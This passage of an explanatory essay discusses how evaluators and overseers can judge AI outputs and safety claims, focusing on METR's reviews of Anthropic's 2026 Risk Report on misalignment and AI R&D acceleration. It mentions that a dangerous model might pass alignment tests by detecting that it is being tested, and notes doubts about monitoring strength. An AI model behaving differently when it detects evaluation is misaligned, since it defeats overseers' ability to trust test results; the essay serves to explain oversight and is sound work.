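Regular users may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden. Evaluators can check by asking raters to guess which model they used. If the guesses are no better than chance, the ratings are unlikely to reflect the models' reputations. But raters who can't identify a model may still prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, so evaluators should also include questions with known answers.

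It is less clear whether reviewers should know who produced the work they check. BCG's managers were most careful when they thought a person had done the work, which is a reason to conceal that an AI did. But a reviewer who knows that a language model wrote a legal brief can start by looking up every citation. An employer could tell reviewers that an AI did the work and what errors it tends to make, but leave out the brand name and the maker's praise for it.

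### Trust in a safety claim

Overseers judging a developer's claim that a whole model is safe can't hide the developer's name, but they can still separate the conclusion from the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their makers did not intend. The report divides this argument into numbered claims, such as that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong.

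METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low as of July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

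METR's reasons for agreeing are more useful than the fact that it agreed, because they help show how long the reassurance will last. If the models are safe because they are weak, the reassurance will stop applying as they improve, but it might last longer if they are safe because of good training and monitoring.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters even though the conclusion may be correct. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and safe models always pass a test. If 80% of the dangerous models also pass, a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the original 10%. If only 10% of the dangerous models pass, the chance falls to about 1%. The developer could announce the same result in both cases.

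A dangerous model might pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic in March 2026 about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the same danger did not adequately support its conclusion.

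The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and these did not alter the conclusions.

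Anthropic withheld much more from a later publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had wide access to private data and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. In response, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement of it, but the table at least shows them where they are relying on that judgement.
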